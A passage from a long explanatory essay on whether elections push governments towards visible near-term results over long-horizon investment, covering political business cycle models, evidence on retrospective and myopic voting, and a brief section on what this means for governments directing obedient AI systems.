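# Do elections select for visible near-term results? Political business cycles, long-term investment and governments that direct AI

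## The claim that elections reward what voters can see soon

Democratic governments regularly choose between policies that benefit people before the next election and policies that benefit them long after it. Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend two years before a vote. It can strengthen the flood defences along a river, which will bring benefits in about fifteen years, or cut taxes, which will give households more money within months. The flood defences may well be worth more, but by polling day voters will have benefited only from the tax cut.

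A long line of work in political science and economics holds that elections push governments towards policies such as tax cuts because voters reward recent, visible results. On this account, incumbents (the leaders or parties in office when an election is held) respond by supplying such results, and those who fail to do so lose office. Over time, the people who govern are therefore the ones who deliver quickly.

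People have long suspected that elections reward what voters can see soon. Drazen (2001), in *The Political Business Cycle After 25 Years*, mentions that Edward Tufte's book on political business cycles begins with a complaint from 1814 about the "damned spurts" of prosperity that Pitt, the British prime minister, used to have "just in the nick of time". In 1975, the economist William Nordhaus modeled this suspicion formally and concluded that a democracy whose voters judge parties on past performance will neglect future generations.

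People often cite evidence for one link as if it established all three. Maloy (2014), in *Linkages of Electoral Accountability*, makes this complaint about research on economic voting, where scholars typically find that incumbents do better in good economic times and infer that elections make politicians work for prosperity. This doesn't follow, because voters may punish a government for a recession without any politician behaving differently as a result.

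### What the terms mean

*Retrospective voting* means judging an incumbent by past results rather than by promises. *Retrospective Voting Reconsidered* (Healy and Malhotra, 2013) describes it as how citizens evaluate government performance, as they perceive it, and act on that evaluation. A voter can therefore reward only what she has noticed. Retrospective voting need not be short-sighted, since a voter could weigh every year of a term equally. *Voter myopia* is the further tendency to give recent or near-term results more weight than the voter would on reflection.

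A *long-horizon investment* is spending or reform whose costs come now and whose benefits come mostly after the next election. Flood defences are one example. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008) gives others, including paying down public debt and slowing global warming. The early cost is essential. Margaret Thatcher's 1986 pension reform in Britain cut future benefits deeply, and the cuts to the earnings-related scheme came into full force only in 2010. Jacobs classes the reform mostly as delayed pain rather than investment. It moved a future burden from taxpayers to pensioners and imposed very little on anyone at the time.

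A *political business cycle* is a swing in growth, unemployment or inflation that follows the election calendar because incumbents want votes. The definition includes the motive because economies can follow the calendar for other reasons. Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, distinguishes these "opportunistic" cycles from "partisan" ones, which appear after an election because the winning party has different economic goals from the loser, and so aren't evidence that anyone was trying to win votes.

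A *political budget cycle* is a swing in taxes, spending or deficits that follows the election calendar, typically with lower taxes and higher spending just before the vote. It is much easier to produce than a cycle in economic growth, because a finance minister can send out cheques before an election but cannot order the economy to grow in time for it. *Reelection or term limits?* points to theoretical work in which budget cycles occur even when voters are fully rational, because voters know less than the incumbent about the incumbent's competence.

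### Incentive and selection

Elections can shape government in two ways, and the three links contain both. The *electoral incentive* is the effect of elections on how a given politician behaves in office, and *electoral selection* is their effect on which politicians hold office. James Madison had both in mind in Federalist 57 when he wrote that a constitution should first obtain wise and virtuous rulers and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. The passage appears in the University of Chicago lecture slides *Influence over Elected Officials* (2019). The modern distinction owes much to Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), which contrasts selecting good types with sanctioning poor performance.

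American governors supply a short example. Some states once limited their governors to a single term and later allowed two. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, used fourteen states that made this switch, with data from 1950 to 2000. Their model assumes that only a competent governor can achieve a good outcome. A competent governor who works hard always achieves it, and one who coasts achieves it with some lower probability *g*. Expected performance is then

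P(competent) × [P(high effort) + P(low effort) × *g*].

Elections make effort worthwhile for governors, which affects the bracket, and remove those who have shown themselves incompetent, which affects the term in front of it.

To isolate the incentive of re-election, they compared first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who could not. Neither group had yet won re-election, so the main difference was whether they could seek it. Under the governors who could run again, spending per head was about 5 percent lower, taxes were about 4 percent lower, and annual growth was roughly two-thirds of a percentage point higher. To estimate the effect of selection, they compared second-term governors with first-term governors, none of whom could run again. Voters had already re-elected the second-term governors once. Under them, spending was about 4 percent lower and taxes were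 about 3 percent lower. This second comparison cannot separate selection from experience, because re-elected governors had also had a full term to learn the job.

Earlier research by Timothy Besley and Anne Case had found that governors barred from running again taxed and spent more than other governors, and then, with more years of data, that the difference was fading. The split allows Alt and colleagues to explain why it faded even though elections still mattered. As states moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit, a growing share of the governors who could not run again had already been re-elected. These governors no longer had the incentive of another election, but voters had already chosen to keep them in office, and the effects of lost incentive and selection roughly cancelled.

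The distinction between incentives and selection matters because the remedies differ. If leaders choose tax cuts over flood defences because they want to be re-elected, changing the rules should change their behaviour quickly: the same leader who put off the defences should be more willing to fund them once they can't run again. If the cause is selection, decades of elections may have filled public life with people who favour quick results by temperament or conviction, and such a leader will go on favouring them in a final term. Changing the rules then works slowly, as new people take office.

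The evidence from these governors does not show which of the two is at work in long-term investment, because taxes, spending, borrowing costs and growth are all results that arrive within a term. A governor could do well on all four while letting flood defences decay. Elections can select only for what voters observe, so if voters see the tax cut but not the state of the flood defences, elections could select very effectively for the wrong quality.

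### What would count as evidence

Showing that voters reward recent and visible results requires evidence that votes respond more to the last part of a term than to the earlier part, and more to visible spending than to long-horizon investment. The evidence on recency is fairly strong. Ray Fair's study of American presidential elections from 1916 to 1976, which Drazen reviews, found that an extra point of growth in the election year brought the incumbent party about one extra point of the vote, and that voters hardly looked back beyond a year or two. Achen (2012), in *When Is Myopic Retrospection Rational?*, reports the same pattern across nearly all such studies, though attention to the recent past need not be a mistake.

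The claim also requires that voters give little credit for benefits that have not arrived. Even a voter who remembered the whole term perfectly would have to thank the government for a basement that will stay dry in the future. The closest evidence is Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparedness, even though they estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about fifteen dollars of later damage. Some research finds that voters do reward preparation, which counts against the claim. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underrate public support for preparedness and could win votes with it.

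Evidence that incumbents respond would come from their conduct, such as budgets, project schedules or decisions that shift as an election approaches, or that differ between leaders who can and cannot run again. The absence of a political business cycle is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because a government may try to create a boom and fail. Drazen finds little sign of election-year booms in developed countries and considers fiscal policy a much more convincing channel than monetary policy, so budgets are a better place to look for a response.

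Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) found evidence against this link in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*. In their survey of more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians, those facing an imminent vote made the same choices as those with years to go. The question was similar to the flood-defence choice. A major bridge is failing, and the council can patch it in a few months for another ten years of use, or spend five years building a new one that will last at least sixty. In every year of the survey, most politicians chose the new bridge. Support fell by about 12 percentage points when the researchers described the traffic problems more vividly, so short-term disruption did affect their choices.

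Politicians who thought voters focus on the short term were also 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters focus on the long term. The vote was hypothetical, and Canadian local incumbents usually win re-election, so the politicians may have had little reason to fear losing. Still, the result suggests that electoral incentives can work through what politicians believe about voters, whether or not those beliefs are true, and that these incentives may be present throughout a term instead of rising towards the end.

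Real decisions can also count against the link. Jacobs points to two American pension reforms. The 1977 law, under Jimmy Carter, imposed the country's largest peacetime tax increase to that point to keep benefits steady for decades. The 1983 law, under Ronald Reagan, took more than half a percent of GDP a year from taxpayers and pensioners through 1989 to keep the system solvent until 2060. Both presidents then stood for re-election; Carter lost and Reagan won by a landslide. Jacobs argues that fear of voters helps explain when governments are able to act, but not what they choose to do. He attributes much of the reforms' success to organised interests, which look further ahead than most voters and will accept early costs when they cannot push a problem onto somebody else.

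Governments may also be short-sighted for reasons unrelated to elections. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, treats electoral risk as one of three hurdles to long-term policy. Another is the difficulty of predicting what such a policy will do. An LSE commentary attributes short-termism to public-sector funding cycles of one to three years as well as electoral politics, and adds that authoritarian states show it too. To show that elections cause the problem, a study must compare cases where electoral pressure differs but other conditions are similar.

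The remaining claim is that incumbents who do not respond lose office. Lost votes are not enough to establish this, since a party can lose five points and keep governing. *Elections and accountability for the economy* explains that scholars disagree about which outcome to measure. Some insist on removal from office, but most accept a change in vote share. The choice makes a large difference. Maloy describes a study by José Antonio Cheibub and Adam Przeworski that measured whether governments survived in all democracies between 1950 and 1990. Almost no economic variable predicted survival, though one measure related to unemployment had a modest effect. In Polish elections in the 1990s, members of a governing coalition were less likely to win re-election when unemployment rose, unless they had switched parties before the vote. About a third of the incumbents who ran again had done so.

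Direct tests of whether loose fiscal policy before an election helps incumbents also conflict. Dubois cites one study in which budget deficits before an election did not improve the chance of re-election, and another in which higher election-year spending widened the incumbent's lead over the main opponent.

Selection also requires the replacements to govern differently. Democratic Audit's *Economic performance does not necessarily improve when under-performing governments are ejected* (2014) compared unemployment across countries and over time, and found little sign that it improved after voters removed a government. In Britain, where Labour lost power in 2010, unemployment stayed at or above its 2010 level for three of the next four years. This is a weak test of selection, because unemployment depends on much besides who is in office. But if elections steadily fill government with people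 who deliver quickly, a new government should produce some quick results.

### Why the question arises for AI

A *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, acts. Voters are the principals of a government, and a government would be the principal of the AI systems it directs. Suppose those systems are capable and *obedient*, meaning that they reliably do what the principal asks, whether or not the request is wise. At present, officials may object to a minister's request, delay it or lack the staff to carry it out, which hinders foolish and sensible requests alike. Obedient AI would remove much of this friction, so more would depend on what governments are rewarded for asking. A government that expects flood defences to win it votes could build them better and sooner, and one that expects a tax cut to win it votes could time the cut more exactly. *Blame the Principals*,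 a Bet On It essay about voters and politicians rather than AI, argues that the main problem in politics is irrational voters, much more than politicians who escape their control. If that is even partly right, obedient AI would carry out the same short-sighted requests more efficiently.

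## Formal models of why incumbents favour the near term

Nordhaus's 1975 model assumes that a government wants only to win the next election, that voters partly forget the early part of a term, and that people base their expectations of inflation on past inflation. Economists soon attacked the assumptions about memory and expectations. Later models showed that incumbents may favour the near term even when voters make no mistakes. The models differ on which incumbents do this, when in the term they do it, and whether voters would gain from stopping them, so researchers can in principle use evidence to tell the models apart.

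### Voters who forget

Dubois sets out a two-period version of Nordhaus's model. Year 1 is the year after an election, and year 2 ends with the next election.

Output follows a Phillips curve, which ties it to unexpected inflation:

Y = Y* + γ(π − πᵉ)

Y is output, Y* is the level of output the economy can sustain, π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, and γ measures how strongly output responds to unexpected inflation. If firms and workers agree on wages expecting 3 percent inflation and prices then rise by 4 percent, labour costs firms less in real terms than they planned, so they produce more.

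The government's standing with voters in a given year is

V = −l(α − (Y − Y*))² − mπ

Voters would like output to be α above Y*. The weights l and m measure how much they dislike falling short of that and how much they dislike inflation. On polling day they add the two years together, but they discount the earlier one:

V₁/(1 + ρ) + V₂

The forgetting rate ρ is zero if voters weigh both years equally and one if year 1 counts half as much as year 2. Nordhaus let expectations adapt to past inflation. Dubois simplifies this by making them naive, so that πᵉ equals last year's inflation and the government can produce a surprise by pushing inflation above that rate.

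The solution starts from the election year. In year 2 the government raises inflation until one more point would lose as many votes through prices as it wins through output, which happens when

π₂ − π₁ = α/γ − m/(2lγ²)

In year 1 inflation has an additional cost. People carry it into year 2 as their expectation, and the government then needs that much more inflation to produce the same boom. This later cost also weighs more heavily, because voters remember year 2 better. Balancing the costs against the gain gives

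π₁ − π₀ = α/γ − m(2 + ρ)/(2lγ²)

If γ = 1, l = 1, m = 2 and α = 2, inflation changes by 2 − (2 + ρ) = −ρ in year 1 and by 2 − 1 = +1 in year 2. With ρ = 1, inflation falls one point after the election and rises one point before the next. Output is correspondingly one point below Y* in year 1 and one point above it in year 2.

A government gets a better score from forgetful voters by creating a slump and then a boom than by keeping inflation steady. Suppose inflation starts at 3 percent. A government that holds it there scores −10 in each of two years, which forgetful voters, who give the first year half weight, remember as −15. A government that creates the cycle scores −13 in the slump and −7 in the boom, which they remember as −13.5. Voters with perfect memories would rate both terms at −20.

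If voters in this model forget nothing (ρ = 0), the post-election slump disappears, with inflation and output steady in year 1, but the pre-election boom remains. It remains because its harm, higher expected inflation the next year, comes after the vote. Inflation therefore ends each term a point higher than it began.

*Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (Nordhaus, 1989) restates the two main predictions of Nordhaus's model. The first is that governments fight inflation early in a term and stimulate the economy as the vote approaches. The second is that the system drifts towards high inflation because voters judge governments on past performance. The first prediction is easy to test against data, since it implies that unemployment falls before elections and rises after them whichever party governs. *Political Cycles in OECD Economies* found that unemployment generally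 did not follow this pattern in 18 rich economies.

### The objection from rational expectations

In April 1975, the month Nordhaus's article appeared, Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace published the paper that launched the rational expectations revolution in economics. They assumed that people use the information they have, including what they know about the government's motives. Wage setters who know that governments inflate before elections will build that inflation into wages. Surprise inflation (π − πᵉ) is then zero, and output stays at Y* whatever the government does. Inflation still annoys voters but no longer raises output, so, as Dubois notes, the government does best by having none in either year.

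Rogoff and Sibert (1988) argued in *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles* that the difficulty goes beyond the Phillips curve. A tax cut leaves people with more money even if they expect it, but it is still unclear why a rational voter would reward one made only because an election is near. She knows that the government is taxing too little this year and will have to make up the difference later. It is also unclear why she should infer anything from the cut about how well the incumbent will govern over the next term.

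Nordhaus called voters "ultrarational" if they have the same information as the parties, are forward-looking, and never forget. Parties facing such voters have no reason to manipulate anything. He pointed out that few researchers had tested whether actual voters fit this description.

### Rational voters who cannot yet see everything

Rogoff and Sibert kept the assumption that voters are rational but dropped the assumption that they have the same information as the government. In their model, a government must provide a fixed level of public services, and a more competent government needs less revenue to do so. It sends out tax bills before the election, when voters cannot yet see how competent it has been. If the bills were too low to fund the services, the government covers the gap after the election by printing money, which does more damage than a tax.

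A low bill is therefore evidence of competence, so almost every government has a reason to set its bill a little too low. Voters know this and allow for it, and in equilibrium they work out the government's competence exactly. The government still has to set its bill too low, because otherwise voters would think it less competent than it is.

In Rogoff and Sibert's model, governments of middling competence distort policy the most. The least competent government possible doesn't distort it at all, since voters will identify it anyway. Popularity for reasons other than competence, such as a likeable leader, makes a competent government distort less and an incompetent one distort more. Rogoff and Sibert also stress that their model gives no direct reason to expect a cycle in unemployment, so the failure to find one counts against Nordhaus's theory but not theirs.

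Public investment enters in Rogoff (1987), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, the working paper behind an article of 1990. The model rests on a budget identity:

g + k = τ + ε

Here g is public consumption, meaning services people use at once, and k is public investment, which comes into use a year later. τ is taxes, and ε is the leader's competence, which works like extra revenue because a good administrator gets more out of the same money. Voters see g and τ immediately, but see k and ε only a year later, after the election.

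Suppose voters notice that taxes have fallen and services have improved. A skilled leader could have achieved this through efficiency, or an unskilled one by taking money from the investment budget, and voters can't tell which until the following year.

An example shows why the competent leader cuts investment too. A country has an income of 27, to which a competent leader adds 3 and an incompetent one adds nothing. Citizens value private consumption, visible spending and investment equally, with diminishing returns to each (their welfare is the sum of the logarithms of the three).

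| Leader and policy | Taxes | Private consumption | Visible spending | Investment | Welfare lost compared with that leader's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent, best policy | 18 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Competent, best policy | 17 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Competent, proving it | 16 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 0.03 |
| Incompetent, copying the proof | 16 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 0.19 |

If the competent leader followed the best policy, an incompetent one could match those taxes and services by cutting investment to 7, which would lower welfare by only 0.04. If winning is worth more than that, the incompetent leader will copy, and voters will be unable to tell the two apart. So the competent leader goes further, to taxes of 16 and visible spending of 11. To copy this, the incompetent leader would have to cut investment to 5, where each further cut sharply reduces welfare. The welfare loss from this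 policy is nearly six times as large for the incompetent leader as for the competent one. If being taken for competent is worth no more than 0.19, the incompetent leader follows the best policy instead, revealing their incompetence.

In Rogoff's model, it is thus competent leaders who overspend on what voters can see and neglect investment, which helps them win. This complicates the claim that elections reward the wrong people, because the elections do select good administrators. But these leaders cut investment to prove their competence, and they will have the same reason to cut it before the next election.

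The model makes predictions that can be tested against budget data. In election years, taxes should fall, visible spending should rise and investment should fall. These shifts should not occur in other years, because voters will learn how competent the government is before the next election. More competent governments should show larger swings. The swings should also be smaller where voters can quickly find out how well the government is doing, because a leader whose competence is already clear does not need to demonstrate it.

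The weakest assumption may be that leaders know their own competence before anyone else does. Nordhaus wrote that a sceptic might observe that "politicians are often the last people to discover their own incompetence". According to Dubois, Susanne Lohmann dropped the assumption in 1998. In her version the government knows no more about its competence than voters do, but it can make itself look better than it is by working harder or using policy tools that voters don't see. An incumbent who doesn't know whether she is competent therefore has as much reason as any other to make her results look better.

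### Whether the cycle is worth having

Rogoff concluded that the pre-election binge may be good for society because voters can learn from it which leaders are competent. He considered a constitutional amendment that would force the government to fix its election-year taxes and spending a year in advance. This would end the binge, but voters would have to vote without knowing how competent their leader was, and the government could not respond to events in the election year.

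Whether voters gain from the binge depends on how common competent leaders are. Rogoff assumes that a leader's skill in one year carries over into the next and then fades, so knowing who is competent helps voters for one year. In the example above, if half of all potential leaders are competent, that knowledge is worth about 0.075 to voters on average and the binge harms them by about 0.016, so a ban would leave them worse off. If nine in ten are competent, the knowledge is worth only 0.026, because a random replacement would probably do well anyway, and the binge harms voters by 0.029. A ban would then leave them slightly better off, before counting the lost flexibility. Rogoff finds the same pattern in general, since a competent leader must cut just as deeply to prove competence when nearly everyone is competent.

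The case for a ban also depends on how much leaders value office. Leaders who got no personal satisfaction from power would set policy for the public's benefit, and a ban would only hinder them. If they valued power enormously, the distortions would be catastrophic and a ban would do less harm than leaving them unchecked.

A partial ban is worse than no ban, because a competent leader already chooses the least wasteful way of proving competence. A rule that blocks this way but leaves others open, as a balanced-budget amendment might, pushes the leader towards a more wasteful one. Rogoff makes the same argument about central bank independence, which takes one instrument away from the government and can make the remaining distortions worse. Letting leaders spend their own money on advertising would not help either, because it costs a competent leader exactly as much as an incompetent one and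 is therefore a poor way to tell them apart.

The argument that partial rules can backfire holds within the model and is a useful warning to anyone who designs them. The claim that the binge does little harm is much weaker, because it depends on what counts as investment. In Rogoff's model, public investment comes into use the year after the government pays for it and lasts only that year. Cutting it loses one year of benefits, and voters discover the cut almost at once.

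Flood defences that take fifteen years to show a benefit meet neither condition. A missed investment may leave people less protected for decades, and several elections will pass before anyone can tell that it was missed. Leaders also lose their reason to behave well between elections, since one who cuts the defences in the first year of a term is no more likely to face the consequences at the next vote than one who cuts them in the last. Rogoff's reasoning, applied to long-term investment, seems to predict a permanent shortfall instead of a cycle. If so, studies that measure only changes around election dates will miss the most serious version of the problem.

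### Public goods that voters find hard to judge

Delay is only one reason why voters may be unable to judge a government by its results. Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, call a public good less visible if its outcomes make it harder to assess the government's competence. The outcome itself may be hard to observe, as with the quality of schooling compared with the number of schools. It may also be easy to observe but have too many causes, as with the literacy rate, which depends on parents and teachers as well as on ministers.

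In their model a government supplies two goods, and the outcome for each is

outcome = ability + effort + noise

Nobody knows the government's ability, including the government, and voters don't see how it divides its effort, which includes money. They see the two outcomes and revise their estimate of its ability, giving more weight to the outcome with less noise. Each outcome's weight is proportional to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its noise.

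Suppose the noise in what voters observe has a variance of 1 for the visible good and 4 for the other, and voters' initial uncertainty about the government's ability also has a variance of 1. An extra unit of the visible good then raises their estimate of that ability by 0.44, and an extra unit of the other raises it by 0.11. A government that wants to be re-elected therefore increases its supply of the visible good until the marginal cost is four times that of the other. If marginal cost rises in proportion to effort, the government supplies four times as much of the visible good as of the other.

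In this calculation, the incumbent divides effort between the two goods according to what each reveals about its ability, regardless of how much voters value them. A planner who served voters would follow their preferences. Mani and Mukand show that the visible good still gets more effort even if voters put almost no value on it. Voters expect this skew and allow for it, so a government that stopped favouring the visible good would look less able than it is.

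Flood defences do badly on this measure compared with a tax cut, which voters can see on their payslips. Most terms pass without a serious flood, whether the defences are good or bad, so voters learn almost nothing from a flood-free term about whether the incumbent maintained them.

Mani and Mukand's main illustration is hunger in India. They cite Amartya Sen's observation that Indian democracy has been remarkably successful at preventing famines but has a poor record on everyday malnutrition. Famine deaths are concentrated in one place and time, whereas malnutrition kills more people without a comparable event. Mani and Mukand argue that the success and the failure are connected, because effort put into the visible problem is partly taken from the less visible one. They also cite cross-country research in which democracies had lower immunisation coverage than autocracies and spent a larger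 share of their health budgets on treatment than on prevention. These examples fit the model but don't test it, since countries differ in many ways besides visibility.

Stronger electoral competition makes governments work harder overall, but it also widens the gap between the visible good and the less visible one, at least at first. Mani and Mukand then change the model so that effort matters more when the government is able. In this version, low expectations can sustain themselves. If voters expect no effort on public health and health improves anyway, they attribute the improvement to luck, so the government has no reason to try. If they expect effort, they credit the improvement to ability, and trying becomes worthwhile.

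In this version the gap widens as a country becomes more democratic, then narrows once competition is strong enough to lift the neglected good out of the trap. Data across countries could refute this hump-shaped relationship. The model is harder to test at any given level of democracy, because it allows different outcomes depending on expectations. Mani and Mukand use it to explain why the Indian state of Kerala and neighbouring Sri Lanka do much better on health and education than comparable places, but it would have fitted equally well if they had done worse.

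Mani and Mukand's model also differs from Rogoff's in a way that evidence could test. In Rogoff's two-type model, only competent leaders distort policy, because only they have competence to demonstrate. In Mani and Mukand's, every government distorts policy, because none knows its own ability. Their model would be favoured if weak administrations neglect what voters can't judge as much as strong ones do.

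### Punishing bad conduct or choosing good leaders

In Rogoff's model, a voter who dislikes the pre-election binge still votes for the leader responsible for it. By polling day the investment is already lost, and the binge has shown her that the leader is competent, while she doesn't know whether the challenger is. She might wish she had threatened to punish the binge, but she would not carry out the threat.

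Fearon contrasts two uses of elections, sanctioning poor performance and selecting good types. He calls one person accountable to another if she is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish her for how she does it. An election gives voters that power, but they also use it to choose who should govern next, and the two uses can conflict. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) summarise a common reading of his argument, that forward-looking voters will always choose whoever promises the better future and so cannot commit to punishing poor past performance. They add that the conflict disappears if politicians differ in whether they are tempted to shirk at all. A poor record is then a sign of a bad type, so voting out an incumbent who has one both punishes poor performance and helps select a better type.

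Even when elections can both motivate politicians and select good ones, more of one may mean less of the other. In *Accountability and Information in Elections*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) start from the fact that voters learn about a politician's quality from results, which also depend on effort. Suppose that with little effort a good politician produces 6 and a poor one produces 2, whereas with great effort they produce 8 and 7. Stronger incentives to make an effort improve both politicians' results but shrink the difference between them from 4 to 1. Because chance also affects results, voters will then struggle to tell which politician they have.

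Stronger re-election incentives make results less informative about a politician's quality when effort substitutes for quality. For instance, extra monitoring of officials helps most when a politician has a poor relationship with the civil service. Ashworth and colleagues show that voters can end up worse off under stronger incentives in such cases. When effort and quality reinforce each other, as when a well-connected minister gets more out of officials on an ambitious reform, stronger incentives give voters both more effort and more informative results. The model therefore predicts that raising the stakes of re-election should make first-term results a worse guide to later performance in some policy areas and a better guide in others, and it would be wrong if the effect had the same direction in every area.

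Most of these models stop after two periods or one re-election. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) model elections that repeat forever. Some politicians are good types who always work, and the rest are opportunists who like office and dislike effort. At each election, voters who care only about the coming term see the incumbent's record, which reflects effort imperfectly, and either keep him or draw a replacement from the pool.

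The answer depends on whether elections can give opportunists enough reason to work all the time. In the simplest case each term produces a good or bad result, and the result matches the incumbent's effort with probability p. Let a term in office be worth 1, let effort cost κ, and let δ be the weight a politician puts on the next term relative to this one. Constant effort is possible only if

δ ≥ κ / [p − (1 − p)(1 − κ)]

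With κ = 0.3, δ must exceed about 0.36 if results match effort 90 percent of the time, and must be at least 0.94 if they match 60 percent of the time. At 55 percent, the required value is above 1, so no amount of patience is enough.

Kartik and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, every equilibrium eventually leads to good government. Opportunists shirk so often that each eventually has a record poor enough for voters to prefer even an unpromising newcomer. Good types sometimes lose office through bad luck, but each has some chance of building a record strong enough to survive any later disappointment. Because the supply of replacements is unlimited, a good type eventually stays in office permanently.

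When the condition holds, results may be better or worse, because there is one equilibrium in which everyone always works and another in which shirking never ends. In the bad equilibrium, voters expect an opportunist who starts well and then slips to stop trying, so they vote out any politician with that record, even though he is still more likely than average to be a good type. Good types who slip through bad luck are voted out too, and turnover never stops. The equilibrium depends on what a country's voters and politicians expect of each other, so two countries with identical institutions could differ indefinitely.

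The finding that weak incentives guarantee eventual selection holds only if some politicians are good types. It does not establish how long selection takes, and if good types are rare and voters lose little by replacing incumbents, newcomers will almost certainly shirk in the meantime. If incumbents also retire or die, good government cannot be permanent, though good types hold office nearly all the time when such exits are rare. It remains an open question whether the result holds when voters think further ahead.

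No finite record can refute a prediction about what happens eventually, but the model also has a more testable implication. If shirking persists indefinitely, voters must sometimes remove incumbents whose reputations are better than a newcomer's. The theory would be hard to reconcile with a country that had decades of poor government but whose voters had only ever removed incumbents with poor reputations.

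For long-horizon investment, the most important condition is that results give some information about effort while the incumbent is still in office. Voters will slowly sort good types from opportunists if results match effort 55 percent of the time, but they cannot sort them at all if the figure is 50 percent, as it may be for flood defences that nothing will test for fifteen years.

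## Election returns: what voters have rewarded

To learn whether voters reward flood defences, a researcher must compare election results in places where the government built them with results in places where it did not. Few policies allow this comparison, but American disaster spending does, because the federal government records its payments by county and purpose, and politicians do not choose when disasters happen.

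### Relief and preparedness in American counties

Healy and Malhotra matched these payments to county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The country has 3,141 counties, though they had to leave out Alaska, which does not report results by county. They sorted federal programmes into two groups. Relief is what the government pays after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness covers flood control, planning for earthquakes and hurricanes, and grants to reduce future damage. They added up each kind of spending over the three years before an election and estimated this equation:

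incumbent party's vote = β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote + county effect + year effect

Damage and spending enter as logarithms of dollars per person, with one dollar added so that zero spending stays at zero. The county effect removes whatever is constant about a county, such as its flood risk, and the year effect removes anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. The equation therefore tests whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that received more than usual.

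Voters rewarded relief spending. The estimate of β₂ was 0.45, so raising relief from $1 to $10 a person increased the vote share of the president's party in that county by about 0.8 percentage points. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000. The estimate for preparedness spending, β₃, was −0.14 with a standard error of 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.07, which rules out a reward close to the size of the one for relief.

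This matters because preparedness spending appears to reduce damage. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with what the government had spent on preparedness there over the previous two election cycles. Governments tend to prepare just after a disaster, when damage would have fallen anyway, so Healy and Malhotra also accounted for earlier damage and relief. This reduced the estimated benefit by about a fifth, but a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending was still associated with a 0.105 percent fall in damage.

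Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so a 0.105 percent reduction saves $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so a 1 percent increase costs $6.7 million. Each additional dollar therefore avoids $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.

The protection lasts longer than that, but it wears out. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4 percent a year and depreciation of 6 percent a year. Over a four-year cycle these divide the value of the benefit by 1.04⁴ × 1.06⁴, or about 1.48. Adding up all future cycles gives

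7.37/1.48 + 7.37/1.48² + 7.37/1.48³ + … = 7.37/0.48 ≈ $15

The figure is rough, because the standard error on the 0.105 alone implies a range from about $3 to about $28, and the interest rate and depreciation are uncertain too. It is also an average, and since governments probably do the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would save less. Even $3 would be a good return, however, and the government was spending very little on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $195 million a year, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

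Healy and Malhotra call these voters myopic because they gave credit for help after a disaster but none for protection against disasters that had not happened yet. The term does not mean that voters forgot earlier help. Relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over the final three years, and voters gave credit for it whenever it came in that period.

They also tested several explanations for this. Voters did not reward even projects that started and finished within one term, so not knowing which president to thank for longer projects does not seem to fully explain the result. Voters also did not respond more to the largest projects, which should be the easiest to notice.

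The best-supported explanation is that voters reward payments to individuals, which has little to do with time. When Healy and Malhotra separated these payments from collective relief such as clearing debris, they found that voters rewarded only the payments. Collective relief won no more votes than preparedness did. Nearly all preparedness spending is collective too, and the 0.4 percent that went to individuals is too little to show how voters would respond to, say, a grant for raising their own house above flood level. The study therefore cannot separate a preference for relief over prevention from a preference for cheques over public works.

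Healy and Malhotra's study also cannot show that voters place no value on prevention. Voters may value it but not know that the government has paid for any, and Healy and Malhotra had no data on media coverage to check this. A presidential vote also combines hundreds of issues, and people can vote differently when asked about only one. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64 percent of Californian voters approved a measure that included $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. In Los Angeles County, 67 percent voted for it, although most of the work would not protect the county.

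Governments may be able to make prevention more noticeable. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran Project Impact, which gave selected communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in planning the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote share of the president's party was 1.9 percentage points more favorable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this result as only suggestive because the agency chose the communities, which may have differed from others in other ways.

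### The election-year economy in the United States

Most other evidence from election returns concerns results voters had already felt, mainly changes in their incomes. It can show whether voters give more weight to recent years than to earlier ones, but not whether they reward governments for benefits still to come.

Achen and Bartels argue in *Musical Chairs* that American voters judge presidents on the economy just before the election. Bartels reported in the Los Angeles Times (2004) that, over 14 elections, each extra percentage point of real income growth in the election year added 4 points to the margin of the president's party, while growth in earlier years added nothing. A 4-point change in the margin is about 2 points of vote share, roughly twice the effect that Fair found. John Kerry's economic adviser had complained that year that a brief, modest improvement did not make up for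 years of poor results, but on these figures voters reward recent growth even when earlier years were poor.

Voters can judge incumbents on an even shorter period. According to Vanderbilt University's *Pocketbook politics and short memories* (2012), Bartels considers growth in real disposable income over the last six months the most reliable economic predictor of how well an incumbent does. Disposable income is income after taxes, plus any government benefits. Unemployment and GDP growth appear to matter much less.

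These estimates use very few elections. Suppose a researcher has 16 of them, income growth typically varies by 2 points from one to the next, and everything else moves the margin by about 6 points. The standard error on the effect of one point of growth is then about

6 / (2 × √16) = 0.75

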